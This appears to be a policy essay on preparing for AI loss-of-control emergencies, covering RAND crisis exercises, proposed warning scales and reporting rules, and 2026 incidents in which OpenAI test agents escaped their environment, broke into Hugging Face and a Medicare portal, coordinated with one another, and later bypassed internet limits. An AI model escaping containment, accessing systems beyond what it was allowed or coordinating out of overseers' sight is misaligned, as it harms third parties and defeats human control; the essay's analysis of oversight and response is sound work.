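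The players' refusal to delay is harder to explain away, because the rules allowed a delay and the facilitator offered one. Even so, players on the last turn of a game have little to gain by waiting, and nobody gets hurt if they are wrong.

### RAND's crises and other exercises

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, players advise the American president on a sudden AI crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. The exercises take two hours and need no preparation, so RAND can repeat them with many groups. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number so far in the hundreds.

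*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading around the world.

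The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan, but if they thought an AI had acted by itself, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. A government can hardly do both, so every group asked for a faster way to find out who was behind an attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of power and water systems. These steps are good candidates for the first response to an uncertain alarm.

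The players found that they had no list of which systems to disconnect first and doubted that the government could disconnect them. They wanted backups for critical services and a channel to Beijing set up in advance. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

The second turn of this exercise was the same whatever the players had decided in the first, so the exercise could show what officials would ask for, but not whether it would have worked. Smith and colleagues suggest giving later groups some of the missing capabilities to see which ones help. They don't name any agency that had adopted any of these capabilities by the time they published.

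RAND has used the same format for other dangers. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises, with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic. The AI Futures Project instead used its roughly 25 exercises to work out what might happen next in *AI 2027*.

Governments have also hosted scenario events. In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a one-day meeting in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, researchers and people from AI companies. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures they discussed, which range from stalled progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. The meeting was closer to a scenario workshop than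 a rehearsal, because participants explored futures and possible policies but did not manage a crisis turn by turn.

### Plans for an AI emergency

Most recommendations in CIGI's summary are about prevention, such as stopping anyone from building superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. This focus seems typical. Gruetzemacher (2026), one of the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, finds that very little work covers what to do after an AI system starts operating outside human control. He proposes a framework that combines a response to contain the system and neutralise the threat with longer-term preparation to make institutions and infrastructure harder to bring down.

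The step between noticing a problem and responding to it is also weak. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) report that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of these incidents and criteria for detecting them, and they want developers to rehearse how staff escalate a warning. They also caution that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources. The Future Society (2026), reporting on a 2025 meeting in Athens, concludes that people detect incidents too late and that response capacity "exists on paper only".

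The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale with five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has seen signs of loss of control. At level 1, signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The scale is a sensible start, but a model that escapes from a controlled test and damages somebody else's live systems could fit level 1 or level 2. If different officials were responsible for each level, they would have to agree on which one applied before anyone acted.

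Some official plans exist. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and that a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposed that the US federal government borrow methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, and used loss of control as one of its test scenarios.

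American and European rules have so far concentrated on reporting. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in the EU's Code of Practice and in California's Senate Bill 53. Signatories to the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the European Commission's AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved, or within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone and, as a separate category, a model deceiving its developer.

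A reporting deadline makes sure that an authority hears about an incident. The authority still needs a plan for the next morning.

### The alarm before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to a METR review reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The attack can be used to test earlier scenarios and plans.

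Smith and colleagues published their report on Robot Insurgency in October 2025, nine months before this broadly similar attack. In both cases, AI agents attacked without being instructed to, and the victims couldn't tell at first who was responsible. The real incident was far milder, and nobody died. Its agents were trying to solve their test, whereas the motives of the agents in RAND's scenario were unknown.

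The exercise also started much later in the story. Its players were cabinet members facing a national crisis. In 2026 the first people with a chance to stop the attack were OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet against the rules, and around this time an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
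| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to start stopping the tests within six hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |

The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. Staff can easily stop a test and run it again later, so even a 14% chance of a real emergency would probably have justified stopping it. A fair judgment of the decision would also depend on how many similar alerts had been false alarms. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand how much the agents were communicating with one another.

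Finding the culprit took some luck. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI itself had been affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began.

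OpenAI is now developing severity-based triggers for attempts to get around boundaries and for unauthorised coordination between agents. The new procedure is meant to make clear who may pause a test, isolate a system or notify a victim. The company is thus specifying, after the event, the actions and responsible people that a contingency plan lists.

The legal column also has a gap. European law requires developers to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the duty applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI says an internal research model caused most of the damage. Other developers could also face the question of whether the duty covers unreleased models, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed models hacking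 real systems in pre-release testing.

### An email about Medicare

While reviewing old test runs after the attack, OpenAI found that another agent had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day, show how slowly the news travelled:

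| Event in 2026 | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented it | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 19 September | 92 |

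Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). OpenAI says the agent reached no patient records.

OpenAI caused most of the delay before the email. It took almost eight weeks to discover the breach and another four to tell anyone in Australia. A five-day limit like the one in the EU's Code would have run out by 17 August. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted more facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he now thinks "it is better to inform even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to notify victims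 immediately and send regular updates.

Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and OpenAI has already told more than 100 organisations about incidents. But a short message with what is known and when the next update will come takes very little effort to send. The same reasoning applies to the first response to an alarm.

The Australian government lost another nine days. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw and rated the incident "low" in impact, which is understandable if the scale measures lost data. But the rating did not reflect that a foreign company's AI had broken into a government system without being told to. A ministerial adviser asked on a Saturday whether anyone had contacted the AI Safety Institute, and nobody had.

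One more trigger could have shortened this. An agency that has reason to think an AI system has entered its network without permission could notify the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator the same day, whatever the damage. An exercise that began with an email in the wrong inbox would test that trigger better than one that began with deaths in Los Angeles. Australia is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome one.

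### A trigger that Anthropic withdrew

A plan can also fail because someone removes its trigger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

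The company argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while less careful ones carried on. This is a serious argument. A pause by one company does little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, and a pledge that everyone expects the company to break is worse than no pledge, because governments may rely on it.

But under the new condition, the commitment doesn't apply in a close race, when pressure to cut corners is strongest. In *AI 2027*, China is two months behind when the committee has to decide whether to stop using an AI it distrusts. A company in that position could keep using the AI without breaking the new policy.

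Later events suggest that competition doesn't rule out every pause. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around limits on internet access during training. The company stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

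These pauses were partial and came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI also set no measurable condition for ending the September pause. It said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to the company that is losing money by waiting.

A pause commitment would be harder to withdraw if rivals had made the same one and outsiders could check it, or if a regulator controlled the trigger. Until then, a government that relies on a company's promise should treat any change to that promise as a signpost in its own plan, and decide beforehand which official will respond and how.
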